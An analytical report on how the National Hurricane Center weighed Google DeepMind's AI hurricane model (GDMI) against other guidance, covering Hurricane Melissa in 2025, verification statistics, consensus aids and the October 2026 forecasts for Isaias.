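- **23 October, 5 p.m. Eastern time, almost five days before landfall.** Melissa's winds were only 40 knots, and its structure had just deteriorated again, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025). The official forecast nonetheless had it reaching 125 knots, which is Category 4. The forecaster wrote that this agreed best with GDMI and, remarkably, was still lower than some of the regional hurricane models.
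- **24 October, 11 a.m.** Every DeepMind member reached at least Category 4. GCANE and Teban54 (2025), in *NATL*, quote the forecaster as writing that the main uncertainty was when the rapid strengthening would begin.
- **24 October, 5 p.m.** The National Hurricane Center raised the peak to 135 knots, just under the 137 knots at which Category 5 begins. Most of the DeepMind members now reached Category 5, and the official forecast was closer to that ensemble than to any other guidance.
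- **25 October, 11 a.m.** About 40 of the 50 members reached Category 5, as they had in earlier runs. The forecaster at the National Hurricane Center was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was uncertain.
- **25 October, 5 p.m., 68 hours before landfall.** The National Hurricane Center forecast a peak of 140 knots, its first explicit forecast of Category 5. The forecaster cited the same four-fifths of the DeepMind members, signs that rapid strengthening had begun, and a run of HAFS that also reached Category 5.

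The discussions show that forecasters sometimes learned more from the individual members than from GDMI. Suppose that two members both peak at 150 knots, one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and that each is at 120 knots on the other day. Their mean is 135 knots on both days, which is below Category 5 even though both members reach it. When the members agree on a storm's eventual strength but not on the timing, as they did for Melissa, the number of members that reach a given strength is a better guide to the danger than the mean.

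The official forecast had lower intensity errors for Melissa than GDMI or any other aid at every range up to four days. However, on the morning before landfall, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025) forecast about 140 knots as Melissa reached Jamaica, which was 20 knots too low. The forecaster, Beven, also wrote that it made no practical difference whether the storm arrived as a Category 4 or a Category 5, since both would cause catastrophic wind damage. By that standard, the 125-knot forecast of 23 October was already a warning of catastrophe, and it mattered less than it might seem that NHC took two more days to forecast a Category 5.

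### How much credit the model deserves for Melissa

Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that its model helped NHC make a historic forecast and issue an advance warning by predicting Melissa's rapid strengthening and landfall in Jamaica. According to Endigest's AI-written summary of the company's post *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa's historic landfall in Jamaica*, the model predicted a Category 5 landfall with 80% confidence five days ahead, when Melissa was a weak tropical depression, and with nearly 100% confidence three days ahead.

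NHC's discussions support the general claim but not those details. Melissa was a tropical storm five days before landfall, and NHC had never classified it as a depression. About three days before landfall, when the summary gives nearly 100% for Category 5, the discussions give four-fifths. That figure counts members that reached Category 5 at any time, which is easier than reaching Jamaica at that strength. DeepMind may have counted from different runs or from its larger ensemble, so the summary's percentages could both be right, but they don't match what forecasters cited in the discussions.

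The claim that the model "enabled" the warning is also too strong. Some physics-based regional models predicted an even stronger hurricane on 23 October, and on 25 October a statistical aid gave a very high probability of rapid strengthening. In *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) say that both the improved regional models and the new AI ensembles gave forecasters the confidence to issue more aggressive intensity forecasts. They call GDMI "very useful" and note that NHC had never before forecast Category 5 for a hurricane that was still Category 1.

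The DeepMind model's clearest contribution was probably the agreement among its ensemble members. Forecasters can easily dismiss a single run that takes a 40-knot storm to Category 4, especially when the storm looks ragged on satellite images, but they have more trouble doing so when all 50 runs agree and regional models that work in a completely different way show the same result. It is impossible to know what the forecasters would have issued without the DeepMind ensemble.

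Hogsett says AI models identified Hurricane Melissa's likely track and intensity very early. He also warns against judging a model by one storm, and says traditional models did better in other cases that year.

### Why the cases have to match

NHC's verification report provides the fairest evidence on the season as a whole. It measures forecasts against the best track and compares models only on cases that all of them forecast, a rule DeepMind also followed in its own tests.

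The rule matters because some storms are much harder to forecast than others, and a model that was unavailable for a difficult storm avoids the errors it would have made there. The official forecast shows how large the effect can be. Across all 148 forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic season, its average track error at 48 hours was 53.4 nautical miles (a nautical mile is about 1.15 miles). In the comparison with GDMI and the other aids, which includes only 135 of those forecasts, the average was 49.2. The 13 excluded forecasts must have missed by about 97 nautical miles on average.

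GDMI's average error at 48 hours was 41.4 nautical miles, which was 7.8 less than the official forecast's error on the same cases. Comparing it with the official average for the whole season would inflate that difference to 12 nautical miles. At five days, GDMI's error was 4.6 nautical miles larger than the official forecast's on the same cases, but the whole-season comparison would make it look 11.1 larger.

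### The season's scores

These are the average Atlantic track errors for 2025, in nautical miles:

| Hours ahead | GDMI | Official forecast | HCCA | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 193 |
| 24 | 26.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 170 |
| 36 | 34.8 | 41.9 | 43.2 | 155 |
| 48 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 135 |
| 60 | 50.8 | 62.2 | 66.3 | 117 |
| 72 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 87.4 | 103 |
| 96 | 111.7 | 113.9 | 118.4 | 78 |
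| 120 | 173.1 | 168.5 | 162.4 | 59 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that GDMI "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. From 24 to 72 hours, however, its errors were 15% to 18% smaller, which is a lot for a forecast that already draws on all the best guidance. The word "slightly" makes more sense on the scale that NHC uses for its charts, which is skill relative to the simple statistical model CLIPER5:

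skill = 100 × (CLIPER5's error − the forecast's error) / CLIPER5's error

At 72 hours, CLIPER5 missed by 293.5 nautical miles. Measured against that error, the official forecast had a skill of 72% and GDMI had a skill of 77%, which means GDMI's error was 17 miles smaller than the official forecast's.

GDMI's advantage had almost disappeared by 96 hours, and at 120 hours both HCCA and the official forecast were more accurate. The physics-based ECMWF model had an error of 174.5 nautical miles at 120 hours, nearly the same as GDMI's, while the GFS had an error of 362.3 nautical miles.

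Intensity was much closer. These are the average Atlantic errors in knots:

| Hours ahead | GDMI | Official forecast | HCCA | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 195 |
| 24 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 174 |
| 36 | 11.2 | 11.7 | 12.4 | 156 |
| 48 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 137 |
| 60 | 13.5 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 119 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 104 |
| 96 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 78 |
| 120 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 59 |

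GDMI was more accurate than the official forecast only from 36 to 60 hours ahead, and by less than one knot. But it beat the specialized regional hurricane models at most lead times, which is striking for a global model on a 28 km grid. GDMI's figures include forecasts made with the old tracker, so they may slightly understate its accuracy by the end of the season.

In the eastern Pacific, the track results were nearly the reverse of those in the Atlantic. GDMI was no better than the official forecast at 12 and 24 hours, but its error was 56.7 nautical miles at 96 hours and 87.3 at 120 hours, compared with 77.8 and 111.9 for the official forecast. Its intensity forecasts were worse than both the official forecast and HCCA at every range. Lowry had reported in November, from Franklin's preliminary figures, that GDMI was the top model for track and intensity in both basins, but the final figures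 don't support that for Pacific intensity.

The long-range results were opposite in the two basins, which is a reason not to make too much of either. The five-day results include only 59 Atlantic forecasts and 49 Pacific ones, all from the few storms that lasted long enough. Many of these forecasts share errors because they are for the same storm, and NHC's tables include no margins of error. The Atlantic lead from 24 to 72 hours is more convincing because it is based on more forecasts and holds at every range in between.

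John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, two of the verification report's four authors, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper. But Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami got similar results. His preliminary five-day errors, reported by TechSpot (2025), were 165 nautical miles for GDMI and 360 for the GFS, compared with 173 and 362 in NHC's final figures. ECMWF's AI model also beat the official forecast, according to a chart of 2025 track errors that Local 10 published.

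The season provided little evidence about storms like Isaias. No hurricane struck the United States in 2025, and Cangialosi and colleagues describe a large gap in activity over the Gulf. Barry, which hit Mexico, was one of the two early storms with no GDMI forecasts.

### The official forecast was not a rival

Hogsett's view that the official forecast beats any single model over many storms agrees with NHC's comparison for 2023 to 2025, which leaves out GDMI, but not with the Atlantic track scores for 2025 alone. Forecasters had access to GDMI for most of the 2025 season and used it, so some of the official forecast's accuracy may come from GDMI, and the scores are not a test of forecasters against AI.

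Lowry thinks the official forecast held up in 2025 probably because forecasters had DeepMind's model to offset the GFS. NHC's errors usually rise and fall with those of the GFS, he writes, yet that year the GFS had its worst five-day errors in 20 years while the official forecast did better than its five-year average. His explanation is plausible for the first three days of the forecast, when GDMI was clearly the best aid. It is weaker at five days, because forecasters could have avoided the GFS's errors just as well by following HCCA or the ECMWF model.

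The official forecast's track error fell between those of GDMI and HCCA at all eight ranges. That would be expected if forecasters were blending the two, as they wrote that they did for Melissa. But at every range from 12 to 72 hours, the official error was closer to HCCA's. Forecasters may have given GDMI less weight than its results justified, although they could not have known those results at the time. Their habit of changing the forecast gradually could also have kept the official error closer to HCCA's.

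## The model becomes a leading track aid, January to September 2026

By the start of 2026, NHC's forecasters knew how the DeepMind model had performed in live use. Norcross (2026) wrote in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI*, a FOX Weather column, that for most of 2025 neither NHC nor outside meteorologists had known how much weight to give the model's forecasts. Norcross, who had a small role in designing how Google presents the model to the public, said the plan for 2026 was to combine it with physics-based models. Wallace Hogsett told the National Weather Service that NHC was now "ready to begin incorporating" the new AI models.

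### GDMI joins the consensus aids

In 2025, forecasters could follow GDMI or ignore it, but NHC's consensus aids did not include it. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, announced on 30 March that NHC would review the make-up of those aids before the new season. According to CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), a notice of 17 April from a research institute at Colorado State University, GDMI's results had led NHC and the institute to start reworking both the simple consensus aids and HCCA to include it. By 1 June, the National Hurricane Center's model list had GDMI in three simple consensus aids:

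| Aid | What it forecasts | Number of inputs | Includes GDMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVCN | Track | 6 | Yes |
| IVCN | Highest wind | 8 | Yes |
| RVCN | How far the winds extend | 7 | Yes |
| ICON | Highest wind | 6 | No |
| HCCA | Track and highest wind | 11 | No |

The list includes six other AI models, two of them older Google models, but no consensus aid uses any of the six. The list doesn't rank the aids or require forecasters to use them, so GDMI's inclusion in the consensus is the clearest formal sign of its new standing.

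The 2025 results explain the change. GDMI's 48-hour track error that year was 41.4 nautical miles, compared with 60.1 for the Atlantic version of the simple track consensus, even though an average usually beats most of its members. GDMI is one of six equal members of TVCN, so it can move the consensus only a little, but its share grows when other members are missing and would reach a third if only three were available.

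Norcross expected the model's main forecast in 2026 to be the average of 1,000 ensemble members, but NHC's June list still defines GDMI as the mean of 50 members. Local 10 reports that Google and NOAA were testing the larger ensemble for NHC's wind speed probabilities. NHC calculates these probabilities with a different system, which generates 1,000 random scenarios for each storm.

The forecast cone, which shows the public where a storm's center will probably go, does not use the DeepMind ensemble either. NHC draws the cone from circles sized to contain two thirds of the official forecast's errors over the previous five seasons. For 2026, the 48-hour circle in the Atlantic had a radius of 62 nautical miles, 5 less than the year before. The cone is therefore the same width whether or not the models agree about a storm, and better forecasts narrow it only gradually.

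### Whether HCCA includes GDMI

HCCA did not include GDMI at the start of the season, according to NHC's list of 1 June. NHC had already updated the simple consensus aids on that list, so it probably left GDMI out of HCCA deliberately. But the work CIRA described in April also covered HCCA, and NHC could have finished it during the summer. It is unclear whether HCCA included GDMI by the time of Isaias in October.

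HCCA is harder to change than a simple average, which may be why GDMI was not in it by June. NHC derives HCCA's coefficients from past forecasts, and GDMI had only one season of live forecasts. Those forecasts did not cover the season's first seven storms across the two basins, and GDMI's tracker changed partway through the season. NHC could get more forecasts by running the model on older storms, but only with versions that DeepMind had not trained on those storms. Otherwise GDMI would look more accurate than it is, and the regression would give it too large a coefficient.

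The answer matters because forecasters often cite the two aids together, and agreement between them looks like confirmation. In a hypothetical case that leaves out HCCA's bias corrections, HCCA's physics-based inputs put a storm at 87.8°W, GDMI puts it at 86.6°W, and the forecaster chooses the midpoint between HCCA and GDMI.

| | HCCA without GDMI | HCCA with GDMI at half the weight |
|---|---|---|
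| HCCA | 87.8°W | 87.2°W |
| GDMI | 86.6°W | 86.6°W |
| Gap between them | 1.2° | 0.6° |
| Midpoint | 87.2°W | 86.9°W |
| DeepMind's share of the midpoint | One half | Three quarters |

Including GDMI in HCCA halves the gap between the two aids, even though nobody has learned anything new about the storm. The forecaster believes the two aids count equally, but three quarters of the forecast comes from the DeepMind model.

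Even without GDMI as an input, HCCA is not fully independent of it. Two of HCCA's nine track inputs are ECMWF's main model and the mean of its ensemble. The DeepMind model starts from ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere. If that estimate makes a ridge of high pressure too weak, all three forecasts could have a storm turning north too soon. Hogsett describes AI models as providing "new, independent guidance", which is fair for their method of calculation but less so for their data. Any errors that GDMI and HCCA share won't cancel when a forecaster averages the two.

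### What forecasters wrote during Iselle

Forecasters repeatedly mentioned GDMI in their discussions of Tropical Storm Iselle, which moved northwest over the eastern Pacific in late August 2026. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 3* (2026), from the evening of 23 August, reported that the forecast track remained very close to HCCA and GDMI. Six hours later, the center's *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 4* (2026) placed the track near the middle of the guidance and closest to those two aids. Katz and Cangialosi (2026), in *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 7*, again placed it very close to both.

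These phrases describe where the track lies, but not why the forecaster put it there. In all three discussions, the forecasters also wrote that the new track was similar to the previous one, so continuity between forecasts could explain its position just as well.

In *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 9* on 25 August, Blake (2026) shifted the forecast track to the left, between HCCA and the DeepMind mean. The guidance had moved that way, which Blake considered consistent with a weakening storm. As a storm loses its tall thunderclouds, low-level winds steer it more, and these would turn Iselle westward. Six hours later, in *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 10*, Blake and Evans (2026) moved the track toward the equator for the same reason. The track was now closest to the DeepMind mean, and they did not mention HCCA.

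The published forecast position for two days ahead moved about 39 miles between Discussions 9 and 10, almost all of it southward. It had moved about 24 miles between Discussions 3 and 4, when the forecaster called the track "very similar" to the previous one.

Blake and Evans explained why they moved the track south but gave no reason for trusting GDMI more than other aids. Their discussion is better evidence of GDMI's influence than the earlier ones, because continuity with the previous forecast can't explain a shift in the track. But the argument about low-level winds might have led them to the same track without GDMI.

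None of these five discussions cites GDMI's accuracy as a reason for keeping the forecast near it. Papin did cite it in the National Hurricane Center's Isaias discussion of 8 October, describing GDMI and HCCA as the best track guidance of the year. Past accuracy may be the easiest reason to give for following an AI model. Hogsett says that forecasters need to understand why such a model produced a particular result, and that researchers are still working on ways to help them.

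Forecasters also used the two aids to forecast Iselle's intensity. On 24 August, the official forecast had the storm reaching 65 knots, just enough for a hurricane. The forecaster described this as consistent with HCCA and the DeepMind model. Iselle's estimated winds reached 60 knots and then fell.

### Results through 6 September

James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief, compiled the season's errors through 6 September for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific together. Local 10 published his preliminary figures on 10 September:

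- **Track:** GDMI was more accurate than the official forecast and every other model in the comparison. It did especially well four and five days ahead, and at five days it led the official forecast by as much as 30%.
- **Intensity:** GDMI was about level with the official forecast, and HCCA was the most accurate aid.

Franklin's comparison left out ECMWF's main competitors to GDMI, a physics-based model and an AI model. The AI model is the more important omission because it had also beaten the official track forecast in 2025. GDMI was therefore the best of the models Franklin compared, but not necessarily the best track model available to NHC.

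Most of the evidence probably came from the Pacific. The Atlantic had no named storm on 10 September, the usual peak of its season, and record wind shear for the time of year was expected to suppress activity in the deep tropics for another week. By then the eastern Pacific had reached Norbert, the 14th name on its list. The Atlantic did not reach its ninth name, Isaias, until October.

In 2025, GDMI had beaten the official five-day track forecast in the eastern Pacific but not in the Atlantic. Its large five-day lead in 2026 and HCCA's advantage in intensity both resemble the earlier Pacific results. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that GDMI's success in 2025 had not been a fluke. But the combined figures were little guide to its accuracy for a storm in the Gulf, where the most important forecasts for Isaias covered only two or three days.

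### Hurricane Lowell and the cost of following every run

In early September, Hurricane Lowell passed close to Kauaʻi and Niʻihau, the westernmost main islands of Hawaii. Its forecast track had shifted well east over the previous 72 hours, which put those islands at risk of a direct hit.

According to Franklin's figures through 8 September, GDMI's track errors for Lowell were substantially lower than those of the official forecast or any other model. But its early runs shifted back and forth before settling on the eastward trend, while NHC moved its track east gradually. When Franklin looked only at successive forecasts for the time of Lowell's closest approach to Hawaii, he thought NHC had converged on the right track faster than GDMI, and with more consistent timing.

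A model can have the lower average error and still be harder to use. These invented figures show how far four successive forecasts place a storm from its eventual position:

| Forecast | Jumpy model | Gradual forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 miles west | 70 miles west |
| Second | 30 miles east | 50 miles west |
| Third | 30 miles west | 30 miles west |
| Fourth | 10 miles east | 10 miles west |
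| Average error | 30 miles | 40 miles |
| Average change between forecasts | 60 miles | 20 miles |

The jumpy model is more accurate on average, but an official deciding whether to evacuate an island would see the forecast track move from one side of the island to the other every six hours. The gradual forecast is less accurate at first but shifts steadily in one direction.

NHC measures this kind of consistency for forecasts four and five days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues report that from 2023 to 2025 the official forecast changed less from cycle to cycle than HCCA and the main American, European and British global models did, in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. That comparison did not include GDMI, so Lowell provided one of the few direct comparisons of GDMI's consistency with NHC's before Isaias. After Lowell, forecasters had a recent reason to wait for a second run before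 making a large change, even when the aid that had moved was their most accurate.

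## The models disagree and the forecast moves east, 5 to 7 October 2026

On 5 October, NHC estimated a 70% chance that a storm would form in the Gulf, according to MyRadar's *Isaias Forming in the Gulf?* (2026). NHC published its first advisory on the afternoon of 6 October and five more by 10 p.m. Central time on 7 October. Over those 30 hours, it moved its forecast track east, issued watches and then warnings, and gave GDMI and HCCA more weight than its other aids.

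No copies of the first six forecast discussions have been found, so this account of the forecasters' reasoning is secondhand. It comes mostly from EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026), a short article that summarizes the 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. forecasts on 7 October. Much of the rest comes from NHC's public advisories and local news reports.

| Advisory | Central time | Winds at the time | Where the forecast pointed | Coastal alerts |
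|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 Oct, 4 p.m. | 35 mph | New Orleans to Panama City Beach | None |
| 2 | 6 Oct, 10 p.m. | 35 mph | Not found | None |
| 3 | 7 Oct, 4 a.m. | 40 mph | Near Mobile, Alabama | None yet |
| 4 | 7 Oct, 10 a.m. | 45 mph | Farther east, but west of GDMI and HCCA | Watches |
| 5 | 7 Oct, 4 p.m. | 65 mph | Northern Gulf coast, "shifting east" | At least the watches |
| 6 | 7 Oct, 10 p.m. | Below 74 mph | Probably near the Alabama–Florida line | Warnings |

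### The first three advisories

In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026), forecaster Cangialosi reported that the depression was about 630 miles southwest of the mouth of the Mississippi, moving east at 5 mph. Cangialosi expected it to continue east or east-northeast for a couple of days, turn northeast by Friday, 9 October, and approach the northern Gulf coast that day as a hurricane.

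The advisory named no landfall point. Klos (2026), in *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf*, a report for the WeatherNation channel, wrote that NHC's initial landfall area ran from New Orleans to Panama City Beach, with the storm at Category 2. That is about 250 miles of coast, so she was probably describing the forecast cone. She also wrote that the ensembles differed, and attributed this to wind shear and dry air in the storm's path.

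Little is known about the second advisory. *Tropical Depression Nine* (2026), from the data aggregator Atmostorm, shows that the storm was 35 miles closer to the Yucatán coast, still had 35 mph winds, and was forecast to have 100 mph winds on Friday.

At 4 a.m. on 7 October the depression became Tropical Storm Isaias. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 3* (2026), forecaster Papin expected rapid strengthening rather than the steady strengthening forecast in the first advisory. The forecast wind speed for Friday rose to 110 mph, 1 mph below the threshold for a Category 3, or "major", hurricane. Atmostorm's *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026) describes the forecast track as passing near Mobile by Saturday, with winds still at 85 mph. NHC's forecast point for Saturday was at 1 a.m., so NHC expected landfall around Friday night.

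Whether GDMI influenced any of these three forecasts is unknown, though both forecasters knew the aid well from reviewing its 2025 results.

### Two stories about one storm

The models had split into two groups early on. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, Lowry (2026) writes that the physics-based models forecast a weaker, slower storm coming ashore near Louisiana or coastal Mississippi, while the AI models forecast a stronger, faster one heading for coastal Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. His figures imply that the physics-based ensembles predicted landfall roughly a day later than DeepMind's did.

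Strength, speed and location were linked. A hurricane drifts with the winds around it, and the National Hurricane Center described those winds in its discussion of 8 October. High pressure east of the Bahamas was building westward, which strengthened the flow from the south over the eastern Gulf. A trough, which is a dip in the high-altitude winds, lay across the northern Gulf coast, and another disturbance coming down from the Rocky Mountains would deepen it over east Texas. Together these would turn Isaias northeast and then north.

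Where Isaias made landfall therefore depended a good deal on how far east it moved before turning north. At 10 a.m. on 7 October it was at 93.6°W. If it moved east at 8 mph for 36 hours and then turned due north, it would cover 288 miles before the turn and reach about 89.1°W. At 6 mph it would cover 216 miles and reach about 90.2°W. This 2 mph difference, which would hardly show on a satellite loop, moves the landfall by more than 60 miles. The real turn was gradual, so these are not forecasts of where Isaias would go, but its landfall was still sensitive to small differences in its eastward speed.

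A storm's strength affects its track because a weaker, shallower storm follows the low-level winds more closely, as in August's forecasts for Iselle. Isaias was in about 20 knots of westerly wind shear, so the winds high up blew more strongly from the west than those near the surface. Those upper winds would carry a tall, strong Isaias east faster than a weak, shallow one.

The shear could also have made a slow storm weaker. The meteorologist Matt Lanza wrote on the evening of 7 October that the worst of the shear lay over the western Gulf and that Isaias was moving away from it. A slower storm would stay under the strong shear for longer, which would keep it weak and shallow, and a shallow storm moves east more slowly still. So a small early disagreement about strength could grow into forecasts of two quite different hurricanes. Neither Lanza nor NHC's 8 October discussion describes this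 whole loop, which is an inference from what they wrote about its parts.

A late arrival might have moved the landfall west for another reason. NHC noted that the guidance showed the track bending slightly westward after landfall, as the trough captured the storm. If Isaias had still been over water a day later, some of that bend could have happened before it reached the coast.

Counting the models on each side would not have shown which forecast was right. The AI group included ensembles from ECMWF and the developers of the GFS as well as DeepMind's, but AI weather models commonly learn from the same ERA5 data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated systems. The physics-based models also share methods and observations.

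The storm's winds increased from 40 mph at 4 a.m. on 7 October to 65 mph at 4 p.m. Weak storms sometimes strengthen briefly and then fall apart, but the increase gave forecasters a reason, independent of any model's track record, to doubt the weaker scenario.

### The morning forecast of 7 October

At 10 a.m., NHC moved the track east but left it west of both GDMI and HCCA, EconoTimes reports. The article doesn't explain why NHC didn't move it farther. The reason was probably continuity with the previous forecast, for which NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy, according to Local 10. Moving partway also made sense because nobody knew yet which group of models was right, and a track between the two groups limits the largest possible error.

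A forecaster can rely heavily on the DeepMind model, GDMI, and still put the official track west of GDMI's. Suppose the physics-based models put the landfall at 88.8°W and GDMI puts it at 86.8°W. A forecaster who chooses 87.4°W is still west of GDMI but has moved 70% of the way toward it. So the morning position shows that the forecaster did not follow GDMI all the way, but it doesn't show that the forecaster distrusted it.

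HCCA's position is more puzzling because it did not include GDMI in June, but on 7 October it was east of the official track, on the same side as the AI models. If its inputs had not changed since June, either its corrections had moved it east or the inputs with the largest coefficients were the more easterly ones. In that case, its agreement with GDMI would be useful support for GDMI's forecast. The agreement would mean less if NHC had added GDMI to HCCA over the summer.

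### How the eastern forecasts affected the watches

NHC issued its first coastal watches with the same advisory. According to EconoTimes, the center attributed them to the stronger and faster forecasts on the eastern side of its guidance. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 4* (2026) lists them:

- **Hurricane watch:** Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida, about 250 miles in a straight line.
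- **Storm surge watch:** the mouth of the Mississippi to Yankeetown, Florida, nearly 400 miles.
- **Tropical storm watch:** a stretch on either side of the hurricane watch, from the line between Jefferson and Plaquemines parishes in Louisiana to west of Bay St. Louis, and from east of Indian Pass to the Aucilla River in Florida.

A hurricane watch lets forecasters alert places the storm might hit, even if the official track doesn't pass through them. The track has to be a single line, and on the morning of 7 October it ran west of GDMI's. But the watch extended past Panama City, so it covered people who would be hit if the AI models were right and who might have felt safe if they had looked only at the track.

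The storm's speed in the eastern forecasts mattered as well as its location. NHC typically issues a watch 48 hours before it expects the first tropical-storm-force winds, because preparing outdoors becomes difficult or dangerous once they arrive. Suppose a storm is moving at 15 mph, its center will reach the coast at 10 p.m. on Friday, and winds of that strength extend 180 miles ahead of it. The winds will arrive 12 hours before the center, at 10 a.m. on Friday, so NHC would issue the watch at 10 a.m. on Wednesday. If the same storm comes ashore a day later, NHC can wait until Thursday morning.

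NHC issued the watches at 10 a.m. on Wednesday. If its forecasters had believed the models that predicted a slower storm, they could have waited for several more advisories, and the models might have agreed by then. But waiting would have left communities in the path of a fast storm with much less time to prepare.

NHC put no part of Louisiana under a hurricane watch, even though the physics-based models had the storm going toward Louisiana or coastal Mississippi. Southeastern Louisiana got a tropical storm watch and, east of the river's mouth, a storm surge watch. The hurricane watch reached from about 80 miles west of Mobile, where the 4 a.m. track had pointed, to about 170 miles east of it.

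Some of that lopsidedness would have been there whatever the AI models predicted. A northbound hurricane in the Gulf does its worst damage on its eastern side, where the wind pushes the sea toward land, so a sensible watch for a storm heading to Mobile would extend farther east than west.

The DeepMind model was part of the reason for the watches, but it is impossible to tell how large a part. Six hours before issuing them, NHC had already written that part of the northern Gulf coast would probably need hurricane watches later that day. The faster forecasts may have confirmed that plan and extended the watches eastward, rather than prompting them. They may also have already influenced the 4 a.m. forecast. EconoTimes refers to forecasts on the eastern side of the guidance in general and doesn't say that NHC singled out GDMI.

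### Wednesday afternoon and the Google ensembles

By the 4 p.m. advisory, the Mississippi television station WXXV was reporting the eastward shift under the headline *Tropical Storm Isaias continues to strengthen, track shifting east* (Lucey, 2026). The headline may refer to the morning's shift or to a second one that afternoon. Lucey also reported that NHC expected landfall on the northern Gulf coast late on Friday or early on Saturday. BocaNewsNow's *HURRICANE CENTER* (2026) reported that Isaias would probably be a hurricane by Thursday morning.

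At about 7 p.m., three hours before the next advisory, Matt Lanza published a detailed look at the Google forecasts in his newsletter, The Eyewall. Lanza (2026), in *Tropical Storm Isaias appears destined for somewhere near the Florida Panhandle*, compared them with what he called the tropical models, presumably the specialized physics-based hurricane models:

| | Google | Tropical models |
|---|---|---|
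| Landfall range | Mobile Bay to Panama City, Florida | Biloxi, Mississippi, to Destin, Florida |
| Peak strength | More likely than not a major hurricane | Mostly Category 1 or 2 |

The two landfall ranges are each about 140 miles wide, and Google's is about 50 miles farther east. They overlap from Mobile Bay to Destin, and Lanza gave people between Mobile and Destin a special warning. This 50-mile difference is much smaller than the disagreement between Louisiana and the Panhandle that Lowry describes. That larger gap may not have closed, though, because Lowry's physics-based group includes the global ensembles, which may have stayed farther west than the hurricane models.

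According to Lanza, the chance that Isaias would peak as a major hurricane was about 75% in Google's 1,000-member ensemble and 50 to 60% in the operational ensemble, which was probably the 50 members behind GDMI.

The gap between those figures is larger than it looks. If the true share is 75%, a random set of 50 members will typically be off by about 6 percentage points:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.06

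A result of 60% or lower would then occur only 1% or 2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation if both ensembles came from the same model and starting time. Lanza may have been comparing runs from different hours, or the ensembles may differ in some way that Google hasn't explained. Either way, a forecaster would have been unwise to treat 75% as a precise probability.

The odds of a major hurricane at landfall were lower, because the models showed wind shear increasing on Friday as the storm neared the coast. About a quarter of the members still had a major hurricane at landfall, about a quarter had a Category 2 hurricane, and roughly half had a Category 1 hurricane or a tropical storm. Between a third and a half of the members that produced a major hurricane still had one at landfall.

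As an average, GDMI could not show this one-in-four chance of a major hurricane at landfall.

Lanza expected Isaias to approach the coast at 15 to 18 mph, which might leave wind shear too little time to weaken it much, and he advised people in Alabama and the Florida Panhandle to prepare for the higher-end outcome. He was not very concerned that the Google and tropical models disagreed on peak strength, because the Gulf coast faced a serious hurricane in either case.

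NHC's 4 a.m. forecast had a peak intensity of 110 mph. Forecasters use five-knot steps, and this was one step below major hurricane strength, which more than half of Google's ensemble members reached.

### The 10 p.m. forecast

By 10 p.m. NHC was issuing warnings, and its track forecast "continued to give greater weight" to GDMI and HCCA, in EconoTimes' words, most likely meaning more weight than to the other aids. "Continued" suggests that forecasters already favored the two aids earlier in the day, which fits a morning track that moved toward them without reaching them. The track may have moved closer to them by night, but the wording doesn't establish that their weight increased.

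The 10 p.m. track probably crossed the coast near 87.6°W, just on the Alabama side of the Florida line and about 25 miles east of Mobile. The next track, issued at 4 a.m. on 8 October, crossed there, and the National Hurricane Center described it as very close to the previous one. Judging by Atmostorm's description of the 4 a.m. forecast on 7 October, the official track had moved east by only a few tens of miles in a day.

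NHC's line was also still well west of Google's forecasts. The middle of Lanza's range for the Google model is near 86.8°W, about 45 miles east of where NHC's line crossed the coast. The middle of his range for the tropical models is near 87.7°W, almost exactly where NHC's line crossed. His ranges are rough, and the middle of a range is not the same as an ensemble mean, so this comparison can't show how much weight NHC actually gave GDMI. But it suggests a forecast that favored GDMI and HCCA could still hedge considerably toward the west.

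When forecasters favored the two aids on the night of 7 October, many of their traditional physics-based models still disagreed. The National Hurricane Center wrote at 4 a.m. that the split between west and east continued.

NHC had expected Isaias to become a hurricane on Thursday morning, but upgraded it hours earlier, at 10:30 p.m.

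## The forecast follows the two favored aids to landfall, 8 to 10 October 2026

NHC issued its seventh Isaias forecast at 4 a.m. Central time on Thursday, 8 October, about 40 hours before landfall. In the accompanying discussion, forecaster Papin named the two aids behind the track, GDMI and HCCA, and gave a reason for preferring them. The discussion is therefore the clearest evidence of how NHC used the DeepMind model in this storm.

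### Papin's reason for the eastern track

The steering pattern Papin described explained why Isaias would turn north over the next 24 to 48 hours, but not how far east it would move first, and the models differed on that distance.

Papin, the National Hurricane Center forecaster, chose between the two groups of models based on the aids' record, writing that GDMI and HCCA "have been our best performing track guidance this year." Papin gave no physical reason to expect the eastern path and identified no specific error in the physics-based models. A year earlier, the forecaster who doubted the GFS at the start of Melissa had cited wind shear.

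GDMI, at least, did have a good record. It led the track comparison that Lowry published in September in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026).

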